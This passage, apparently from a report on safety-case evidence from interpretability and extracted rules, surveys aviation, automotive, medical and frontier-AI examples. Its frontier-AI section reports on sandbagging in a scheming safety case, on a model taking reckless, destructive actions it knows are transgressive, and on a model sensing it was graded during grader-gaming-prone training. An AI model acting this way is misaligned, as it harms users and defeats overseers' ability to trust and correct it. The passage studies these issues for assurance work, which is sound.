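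These findings are compatible. Both studies made useful predictions from internal evidence, but Li and colleagues show that a feature can be predictive without having the role people would naturally give it. Li and colleagues also had 270 networks to compare, while a safety case usually covers only one, with no record of how similar networks behaved on the inputs that matter.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

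Sometimes the available evidence cannot determine which explanation is right, a problem known as non-identifiability. It often arises when two features of the input are correlated. Suppose a braking network receives the distance to an object and the object's height in a camera image. Every object in the training data is a car 1.5 m high, which appears 75 pixels tall at 20 m and taller when it is closer. Two rules then match the network on the whole log:

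- Brake if the object is under 20 m away.
- Brake if the object appears more than 75 pixels tall.

The distance rule and the image-height rule give different answers for a child 1 m tall at 15 m, who appears only about 67 pixels tall. If the network brakes for the child, engineers can reject the image-height rule. But the network might brake when an object is either close or tall in the image. To rule that out, they need another test, such as a lorry 4 m high at 40 m, which appears 100 pixels tall. Each test eliminates some explanations, but others always remain that differ only on inputs nobody has tried.

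Testing more inputs cannot distinguish between two explanations that imply the same output for every input, like the two methods of multiplication in the previous section. That would require evidence about the network's internal calculations.

Internal evidence may not be enough either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

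They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They used a stricter test, in which changing the values of those neurons had to change the network's output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons. So a successful intervention doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one possible.

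Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear how far the result applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

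Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, because many were equally simple or nearly so. Scores for comparing circuits are also unreliable. Researchers often score a circuit by replacing the activity in the rest of the model with values from other inputs and measuring how much the output changes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits this way. In one set of experiments, the better-scoring circuit did worse on new test inputs in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Using average values as the replacement raised the highest rate from 24.4% to 46.2%, which is not much better than choosing at random.

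Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and both are useful. Similarly, a safety claim about a network's outputs can rest on any explanation that gives the right output throughout the hazard region. But a claim about how the network produces those outputs needs more support. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, engineers cannot use either one as evidence that the network works that way.

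### Explanations that do not depend on what the network learned

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. In one of their 2018 sanity checks for these maps, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change a great deal, but some methods produced almost the same map as before. Those maps mostly showed the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the network has learned.

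Sparse autoencoders share this problem with saliency maps. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, notes that sparse autoencoders also give plausible interpretations of untrained networks. Some of the structure they find may come from the input data or from the researchers' expectations. A feature's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it, though some features found in trained networks may still be meaningful. Decision trees fitted to a network's outputs are less vulnerable to this problem, since randomising the weights changes the outputs and therefore the tree.

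A saliency map can also fail to distinguish between a network's possible answers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct answer make it seem more informative than it is.

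### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS dispute

Rudin also argues more generally that any explanation of an opaque model by a separate, simpler model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, people would not need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who do not know which tenth cannot rely on any of them.

This objection is strong against a surrogate that covers every input and is supported only by an average score. It is weaker against the proved rules described earlier, which can be incomplete without being wrong. A surrogate with errors can also still support some claims. For example, one that is wrong only about objects 100 m away could support a claim about objects under 20 m away, provided that engineers can show where its errors are.

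Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in the US justice system to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, and race affected this model's predictions even after allowing for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that COMPAS itself depended on race.

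Rudin objects that COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Suppose its score falls steeply with age until 30 and hardly changes after that. A linear model cannot fit this curve. If one racial group in the data is younger on average than another, adding race to the linear model can partly make up for the poor fit, even if COMPAS never uses race.

The objection shows that the inference was unreliable, but not that COMPAS ignores race. Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race except through other factors correlated with it. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS gave high-risk scores more often to Black defendants who did not reoffend than to white defendants who did not. That finding compares the scores with whether defendants later reoffended, so it doesn't depend on the linear model.

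Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. One such model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid opaque models when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

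This recommendation is most practical for data with a few meaningful features, such as age and criminal record. Rudin argues that complex models often have little or no advantage on such data, and she is hopeful that vision models can be made more interpretable too. But nobody has built an interpretable model with the abilities of a modern language model, so developers who want those abilities still need evidence about an opaque one.

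Several philosophers and researchers have replied to Rudin. *SIDEs* (2024) points out that scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, so falsehood alone is not the problem. It proposes a framework for separating successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single decisions can reveal details that a global account misses, and that researchers should refine and test such explanations within stated limits instead of abandoning them.

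These replies are a persuasive defence of explanations in general, but they set a demanding standard for safety evidence. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows roughly how large its effect is and when it matters, but engineers often have no such estimate of a surrogate's errors in the hazard region. An explanation can also be deliberately misleading, so it matters who produced it and whether anyone else has checked it.

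### Explanations that add no predictive power

An explanation that correctly identifies the cause of a behaviour should help people predict what happens when that cause is removed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, applied this test to tools that read a language model's activations. The study uses an automated procedure called CHIVE, in which an AI agent finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompt to discover the cause.

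In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called "randomNum", with parameters "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function can return. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

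Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma showed a behaviour. About half were true. They gave each claim to another AI model, the predictor, along with a transcript of the original prompt and response. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one of three tools:

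- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at chosen points in the text, with a short description of each.

The table shows how well three predictors separated true claims from false ones. Each score is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

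| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score much worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when they allowed more uses of the tools or tried to improve the instructions.

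The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the autoencoder's descriptions made Claude more likely to predict no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 true claims, only three had a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour.

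Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the setting would matter from 56% to 32%.

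Of these tools, the sparse autoencoder is the closest to a surrogate, because it rebuilds each activation from a small number of features. An activation oracle is not a surrogate, because it does not imitate any part of the model. The study did not test transcoders or attribution graphs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough to support causal claims, in which case tools that use the model's weights or circuits might do better.

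In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several other reasons why the result does not settle whether the tools are useful. Anyone with access to the model could answer these questions by making the edit and running the model again, whereas developers mostly need such tools when they cannot check directly. The predictors could not intervene on the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues still consider a failure on simple cases discouraging for harder ones.

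The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and asked others to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped because this training leaves unusual content in the activations, such as a secret word that is not in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviour are usually ordinary features of the prompt, which do not stand out. This supports the concern in the previous section that reviewers who can find planted deception may still miss deception that arises in ordinary training.

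The comparison with a predictor that has only the transcript shows how much the tools contribute. Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, for example to support a claim that a model regarded an action as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these case studies do not include such a comparison, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools only as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on checkable cases.

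## How extracted rules have been used in safety cases

Since at least the early 2000s, engineers have proposed using extracted rules as evidence that neural networks are safe. In most of these proposals, they paid more attention to the content of the rules than to whether the network's behavior matched them. Later researchers working on medical and frontier AI systems used other kinds of explanation and usually relied on them less.

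### A network that kept learning in flight

NASA and its partners flew a modified F-15 fighter with two types of neural network in its control system. One was trained before the flight and then left unchanged, and it estimated how the aircraft normally responds to its controls. The other kept learning during flight so that the system could adapt if, for instance, an actuator failed. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias asked whether extracted rules could help engineers verify the network that kept learning.

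This network stores a set of points among its possible inputs and handles each new input according to the nearest point. The region around each point is called a cell. The algorithm extracts one rule per cell:

1. Find the nearest point for each training example.
2. Group the examples that share a nearest point.
3. For each variable, find the smallest and largest values in the group.
4. Write these ranges as a rule.

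One of the resulting rules applies when the speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774 and three other measurements are in similarly narrow ranges. It gives a range of 0.346 to 0.409 for the number that describes how the aircraft's pitching depends on its angle of attack.

Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with two project documents that set out the expected ranges of inputs and outputs. A rule that went outside those ranges would indicate a fault. For example, if engineers started the network with two points at zero, some cells might extend beyond the conditions in which the aircraft can fly, and the rules would then include a speed or altitude of zero. Engineers could also compare neighbouring rules to check that the outputs change smoothly between cells. Darrah and colleagues describe these faults as possibilities and do not report finding any.

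The safety claim was that the network's inputs and outputs stay within the documented ranges. Darrah and colleagues reported how often the rules agreed with the network only for a different task, classifying 150 iris flowers by species, where the two matched on 82% of the flowers. That result is weak evidence of how accurate the flight rules are. They had not decided how to measure accuracy on the flight data, which came from a simulator, but planned to examine how much of the input space the rules covered and how far the edges of the rules were from the edges of the cells.

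None of three published flight rules applies at Mach 0.7739, because one stops at Mach 0.7738 and the next starts at Mach 0.77404. Gaps like this arise because the rules' input ranges come from the training examples. The output ranges seem to come from those examples too. If so, the rules describe the training examples and not necessarily what the network learned.

The rules also describe boxes, while the cells can have sloping sides. Darrah and colleagues considered describing the cells more exactly, but warned that the result might be no easier to understand than the network's weights. Later work used a geometric method to extract rules from the same type of network, and those rules agreed completely with one trained instance.

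Even extracted rules that agree completely with the network do so only until its next update. If an actuator failed in flight, the network would start to change, and the rules would go out of date just when its outputs mattered most. Repeated extraction could show how the network had changed, but not what it would do after its next update.

### Safety criteria and a template

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, set out what a safety case for a network would need to establish. They wrote in the early 2000s, when networks in safety-critical systems typically only gave advice. They propose four criteria:

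- The network carries out the intended function, or a well-defined part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns.
- It tolerates inputs from outside the specified set.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly think decompositional extraction, which works from individual neurons and weights, could help show that a network carries out its intended function. They consider pedagogical methods insufficient because these leave the network a black box.

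This distinction matters less than it seems, because decompositional rules can also be wrong, and a proved rule holds however engineers found it.

Predictability would have been the hardest property for the F-15 network to achieve. Kurd and Kelly suggest that engineers could let a network learn during development but not after deployment. An extracted rule set would then stay valid, but the F-15 network would lose the ability to adapt, which was the reason for using a network. Kurd and Kelly do not apply their criteria to a particular network, and they leave the detailed arguments to later work.

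Schwalbe and Schels (2020), working at the car-parts company Continental, included extracted rules in a safety-case template for neural networks in vehicles. They present it in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, named after the main functional safety standard for vehicles. To argue that a network is unlikely to contain systematic faults, the template uses evidence from tests, evidence of robustness, and evidence that the network's internal logic is sound. The goal "Extracted rules sensible" is part of the argument about internal logic.

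Experts decide whether a rule is sensible, meaning beneficial or necessary for the network's task. For example, a network that reads speed-limit signs should be able to tell digits apart. The template has no goal requiring the rules to match the network, so experts could approve rules that the network does not follow.

Simplification makes this more likely. The tiny braking network described earlier has a quirk that discourages braking for objects closer than 3 m. A small decision tree that leaves out this quirk will look more sensible to an expert than an accurate tree that includes it.

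Expert approval of extracted rules is weak evidence that a network is sound if the experts would also approve the rules of many faulty networks. Suppose they would approve the rules for 95% of sound networks and 80% of faulty ones. An engineer who was 90% confident that a network was sound should be only 91.4% confident after the experts approve. Disapproval is more useful, because engineers can check the rule that seemed strange against the network.

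Another goal in the template, "Domain knowledge included", avoids the problem because engineers write the rule themselves instead of extracting it from the network. They write a rule, such as that a planned path must keep a safe distance from obstacles, and then try to prove that the network obeys it.

Schwalbe and Schels tested neither goal. They looked for the concept of a digit inside a small traffic-sign classifier that was 98.2% accurate. Their best method for locating the digit 3 scored 0.473 on average, where 1 would mean a perfect overlap with the digit's true position. The concepts needed to write readable rules were hard to extract even from a network this small.

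### Rules for a solver to check

In *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, Beyene and Sahu (2022) gave extracted rules to a program instead of a human reviewer. Two years earlier, they had argued in a position paper that extracted rules could serve as safety evidence, using handwritten digits as an example. In the later paper, they try to prove that a simulated self-driving car avoids collisions. They worked with rules because proving properties of networks directly was slow. They mention a verifier that took about 14 hours to check one property of a network with 300 ReLU units.

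The method translates the rules into constrained Horn clauses, which are if-then formulas that can contain an unknown condition. A solver looks for a condition that makes all the formulas true. To prove that a car never collides, for example, the solver could look for a set of situations with these properties:

- It includes every permitted starting situation.
- If the car is in one of these situations and follows the rules, its next situation is also in the set.
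- No situation in the set is a collision.

Beyene and Sahu treat driving as a game in which the extracted rules determine the car's moves and the other vehicles can make any move within set limits. They ran a solver for this game on four scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator.

| Scenario | Extracted rules | Average conditions per rule | Solver's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 2,065 | 14.5 | unsat | 123 s |
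| One turn | 1,382 | 13.8 | sat | 574 s |
| Several turns | 12,414 | 20.5 | unsat | 730 s |
| Route with traffic | 5,661 | 17.4 | sat | 2,575 s |

The paper does not explain which result means the car is safe. For Horn clauses, "sat" usually means the solver found a suitable condition and so proved the property. On that reading, the rules were safe in traffic but not when driving straight.

The part of the safety condition about distance also has no effect. The condition requires the angle between the vehicles' paths to be at least 60°, which already excludes the case the distance part is meant to rule out, where the angle is at most 15° and the distance is short. This may be a misprint, but a proof of the condition as printed would not show that the car keeps its distance.

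Beyene and Sahu give no figure for how often the rules match the network. A perfect match looks impossible, because the network's input is a camera image, while the rules use only the positions, speeds and directions of the vehicles. The network might respond differently to two images that differ only in lighting, but the rules could not. The rules are also too long to read, since the largest set contains about 254,000 conditions. The result therefore applies to the surrogate, and nothing connects it to the network. Engineers could still have taken any failures the solver found and replayed them in CARLA with the network driving.

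### Explanations for clinicians

A safety case can also treat interpretability as a property the system needs. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer an argument pattern for this, a standard form of argument that engineers fill in for their own system. A pattern contains no evidence, so engineers still have to show that their explanations are right.

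How much evidence a project needs depends on why it wants the system to be interpretable. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* notes that one project may need to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot permit any accident and needs to predict the system's behaviour. Ward's *Interpretability techniques* calls these retrospective and prospective understanding. Retrospective explanations are easier to check because, after an accident, engineers know the input and can run the network on variations of it, whereas a prediction may concern inputs nobody has thought of.

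*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Jia, McDermid and colleagues, includes the most detailed worked example. A network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean urgently reinserting it, and removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues chose a network, even though it needs separate explanations, because it was better than simpler models at separating patients who would be ready from those who would not. It scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

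Jia and colleagues first used an explanation for debugging. Some patients in the data had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. To see whether these patients should be in the training data, Jia and colleagues trained one network with them and one without. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained with these patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to have the tube removed.

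Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an error. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again, so Jia and colleagues left this group out of the training data. The evidence for doing so is thin. It concerns one test patient, chosen because the networks disagreed, and including the group changed overall accuracy only slightly. But a mistake would affect only the choice of training data, and developers can test the resulting network in the usual way.

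For clinical review, Jia and colleagues ranked the network's inputs by average importance. The most important were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. The ranking matched published guidance and the views of the clinicians consulted, and it supports the claim that the network relies on medically relevant factors.

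They considered extracted rules for this purpose and decided against them. In complex cases, clinicians often have no agreed rules to compare with the extracted ones, and they find it easier to agree on which factors matter. Even a rule with perfect accuracy on test data may fail to convince an individual clinician. These are good reasons for showing clinicians a ranking, but agreement is easier partly because a ranking leaves out how the network combines the factors. A network could rely on all the right measurements and still combine them dangerously. An average over all patients could also hide a small group for whom age matters a great deal.

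Jia and colleagues also looked for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. For a 78-year-old patient whom the network predicted should stay on the ventilator, every reversal their search found changed at least five of the 25 inputs. They take this as a sign of robustness for this patient and say that a general claim would need many more such examples. Even for this patient, the search does not rule out a smaller change that would work.

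In the safety argument, these explanations support narrow claims about training, relevance and robustness. The claims about robustness, data quality and software correctness are left unfinished. Jia and colleagues, who did not put the network into use, conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that the network would often need clinical trials as well.

### Frontier AI

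In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation. It used tests on a range of tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

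*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of the case by six people outside the company. They spent about four person-months on it, using the Assurance 2.0 method described in the first section. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

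The reviewers also found that the evidence did not match the claim, because the tests measure behaviour on particular tasks while the claim is that dangerous internal capabilities are absent. They argue that behavioural tests of a black box cannot justify a high-stakes deployment by themselves. Evidence from inside the model can also be limited to particular inputs, as attribution graphs are.

The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires stealth, an objection that does not depend on the model's internals. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, though no one was hiding anything. Their other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of the $1 billion loss they use to define severe harm. If they are right, the safety argument would be incomplete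 even with a perfect method for detecting stealth. They add that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind, and that they could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment.

Developers also report findings about model internals in system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If this is right, it rules out the more comforting explanation that the model doesn't realise it is overstepping. The analyses don't show that this awareness affects what the model does, and the CHIVE study is a reason for caution about such causal claims.

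Internal evidence can also reveal things that a model's output does not. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the same card, describes training on coding tasks where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader. In about 24% of these episodes, interpretability tools detected signs that the model thought someone was grading it, which it almost never mentioned in its output. This affected how the model presented its work but not the code. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how often the tools miss such signs or raise false alarms.

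Two papers from 2026 propose changes to frontier safety cases that would affect how developers use such findings. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that current safety cases start too late. Developers typically finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Makers of aircraft engines also run tests, but their argument depends mainly on design decisions made throughout development to reduce known hazards. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers likewise to identify hazards early, reduce the risks and record what remains until they retire the system.

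These safety cases give interpretability a modest role, as a source of qualitative understanding that can inform risk assessment. Such evidence would be useful early, because a developer who finds a suspicious feature during training can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes, without first having to prove the explanation correct.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. A safety case would have the same defect if it went straight from a finding about a transcoder to a claim about the language model. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proof can fill such gaps for general-purpose networks, because the networks are so complex.

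Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case may look coherent although nobody properly understands it, because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents. The paper proposes that the case should justify why the available understanding is enough for the decision to approve a system, and that the decision-maker should write a personal statement of what they understand.

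The justification has to list "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but help people understand the system. For each one, the case must include an argument that it is true enough for the decision. A surrogate fits this description well. A decision tree that gets the braking distance wrong by 1 m may be true enough for choosing which sensors to improve, but not for setting the minimum following distance between vehicles. Listing a surrogate this way would at least mean that it had to be defended for a particular use.

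In the personal statement, decision-makers separate what they can explain themselves from what they accept on trust, and give reasons for the trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive who cannot follow an attribution graph could still approve a system, but would have to justify relying on the people who can. The paper applies this to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It proposes tests of the decision-maker's understanding but does not try them on anyone, so it is unclear whether they would identify someone who had only learned the right phrases.

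### Four roles

The explanations in these examples had four different roles, and the amount of agreement they need with the network depends on the role.

An explanation used to find hazards only has to suggest where to look. A rule that included an altitude of zero would have led the F-15 engineers to a particular cell, where they could have examined the network. An inaccurate explanation wastes engineers' time but does not make the system look safer than it is.

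In debugging, developers use an explanation to decide what to change, and the changed network's performance is the evidence for the safety case. If the ventilator network predicts well without the excluded patients, it does not matter whether the influence functions correctly identified the cause of the original error.

An explanation used as corroboration adds to confidence that comes mainly from other evidence. It adds less if the explanation and the other evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Jia and colleagues calculated the importance ranking and the performance scores from the same hospital records. If those records included too few patients with a rare lung disease, both results could look good even if the network performed poorly for those patients.

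Direct support for a claim is the most demanding role, because the argument fails if the network does not follow the rules. Kurd and Kelly intended decompositional rules for this role, and Beyene and Sahu needed it for their proof about collisions. Neither paper shows that a deployed network follows its extracted rules. The geometric rules for the F-15 type of network came closest, since they matched one trained instance completely, but engineers would have had to stop the network learning to use them as direct support.

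## Criteria for accepting a surrogate as evidence

No final standard or official guidance in aviation or the car industry appears to set an explicit test for accepting a surrogate or an extracted rule as evidence about a network. The existing documents call for explanations, sometimes for valid ones, but leave developers to decide how to show validity.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers explanations in the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024. Applicants should identify why each group needs explanations (objective EXP-02) and document the methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). One need is to help show that unintended behaviours are absent, which is what a safety engineer would want from an extracted rule. The guidance mentions local approximation and saliency maps only as examples of possible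 methods.

In objective EXP-17, EASA asks applicants to ensure that the explanations given to users are valid. This is the closest its guidance comes to a criterion for accepting a surrogate. EASA suggests ways to comply with each of the six preceding objectives, but none for this one. It also treats confidence in a network's performance as a prerequisite for explaining the network, so an explanation cannot make up for poor test results.

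Two further objectives cover the reverse case, where a machine-learning model is the surrogate for a slower physics simulation. Applicants should record how accurate the simulation is (SU-01) and identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces (SU-02). EASA calls such a surrogate "another step away from reality". The same reasoning would also apply to a decision tree that stands in for a network, but EASA does not extend it to that case.

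Aviation rules on AI are still developing. EASA (2026) lists two newer proposals, a set of specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025 and a third issue of the guidance from June 2026. According to EASA's consultation notice (2026), the third issue adds symbolic AI, which could matter to engineers who deploy extracted rules in place of a network. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, the first aviation standard devoted to governing AI.

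For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which ISO marked for revision in February 2026. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined it and three other safety documents in *Output Type Before Quality* and found that they describe required outcomes without prescribing methods. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and calls for an analysis of how faults and insufficiencies lead to errors.

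Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA turned these requirements into 19 criteria. One is that an explanation used to identify hazards must contain a directed path from an input condition to a hazardous behaviour. SHAP fails this criterion because a ranking of features has no direction. The criteria depend on a strict reading of the word "causal", and the researchers did all the scoring themselves. They did not score extracted rules. A rule such as "if the object is close, brake" has a direction, but if engineers fitted it to a driving log, it may show only that closeness and braking tend to occur together. An explanation of the right type can still be wrong, and Priyadershi and colleagues call checking its content the open challenge.

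The University of York's guidance is clearer about what to check. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward says that safety-related systems need explanations that both satisfy the people who use them and are faithful to the model. The guidance sets no threshold for either. General AI law is no more specific. Burden, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) note that the EU AI Act creates obligations about explanations without concrete technical requirements.

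### Ten criteria

Engineers therefore have to assemble their own criteria. The ones below combine the guidance with research from earlier sections. They apply in full when a surrogate directly supports a claim, which is the most demanding of the four roles described in the previous section.

| Criterion | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim states its region and input distribution | Readers apply a result to inputs it never covered |
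| Agreement is shown at the level of the claim | Matching outputs pass for proof about a whole region or about reasons |
| Tests cover the hazard region directly | A good average hides failures on rare, dangerous inputs |
| Someone has searched for disagreements | Random tests miss disagreements that a directed search would find |
| The test data played no part in building the surrogate | The fidelity score is too high |
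| Predictions about interventions held on the network | A correlation passes for a cause |
| The surrogate adds something to plain testing | The safety case gets longer but no stronger |
| The evidence belongs to one version of the network | The network changes and the evidence goes out of date |
| The extraction tool is trustworthy, or someone has checked its output | A bug produces a false rule |
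| Known defeaters have answers | Reviewers accept evidence that has failed before in the same way |

In the discussion that follows, "synthesis" marks a requirement that no single source states.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a safety requirement as a contract:

for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) holds,

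where *A* is a set of assumptions about the input, *M*(*i*) is the system's output and *G* is what the output must satisfy. An extracted rule has the same form, so engineers can compare the two directly. Burton thinks that nobody can prove such a contract for every input of a realistic system, and offers a weaker version, in which the probability that *G* holds, given *A*, must reach a set level. That probability depends on the operating distribution, which nobody knows exactly for something as complex as driving.

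To meet the first criterion, a claim should specify which version it is and give the limits of the region in measurable units. If it concerns a probability, it should also name the distribution. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a 2026 post on AI assurance, adds that the safety case should state what would break these assumptions and how anyone would notice. For the braking network, engineers could monitor how often vehicles encounter close objects and review the evidence if that frequency diverges from the one in the test log.

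The requirement to show agreement at the level of the claim is a synthesis. A random sample of outputs is enough for a claim about average behaviour, but a claim about every input in a region needs a proof about the network, or a surrogate with a proven error limit and enough margin to absorb that error. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns neural networks in aircraft, cites EASA's guidance for the point that no finite set of tests can certify correctness across a large input space.

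Claims about reasons need more care, because measures of faithfulness can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common measures. Two of them work by removing information. Sufficiency requires that the model's score hardly falls when only the features named in the explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness requires that the score falls a lot when those features are deleted.

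Suppose a braking network receives the closing speed and two distance measurements, one from radar and one from a camera. Its score for "brake" is 0.9. In one explanation, the radar distance caused the decision, and in another, the closing speed did.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Radar distance | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Closing speed | 0.2 | 0.6 |

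Radar distance ranks higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the score by itself. Closing speed ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the camera can replace the radar but nothing can replace the speed. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is meant to show and where people will use it. Engineers should delete the speed to test a claim that the network depends on it, and keep only the radar to test a claim that radar alone is enough to make the network brake.

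### Testing where it matters

The criterion of testing the hazard region directly comes from EASA's guidance. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the conditions a system is designed for. It suggests dividing those conditions into small cells and checking each for enough data and stable behaviour.

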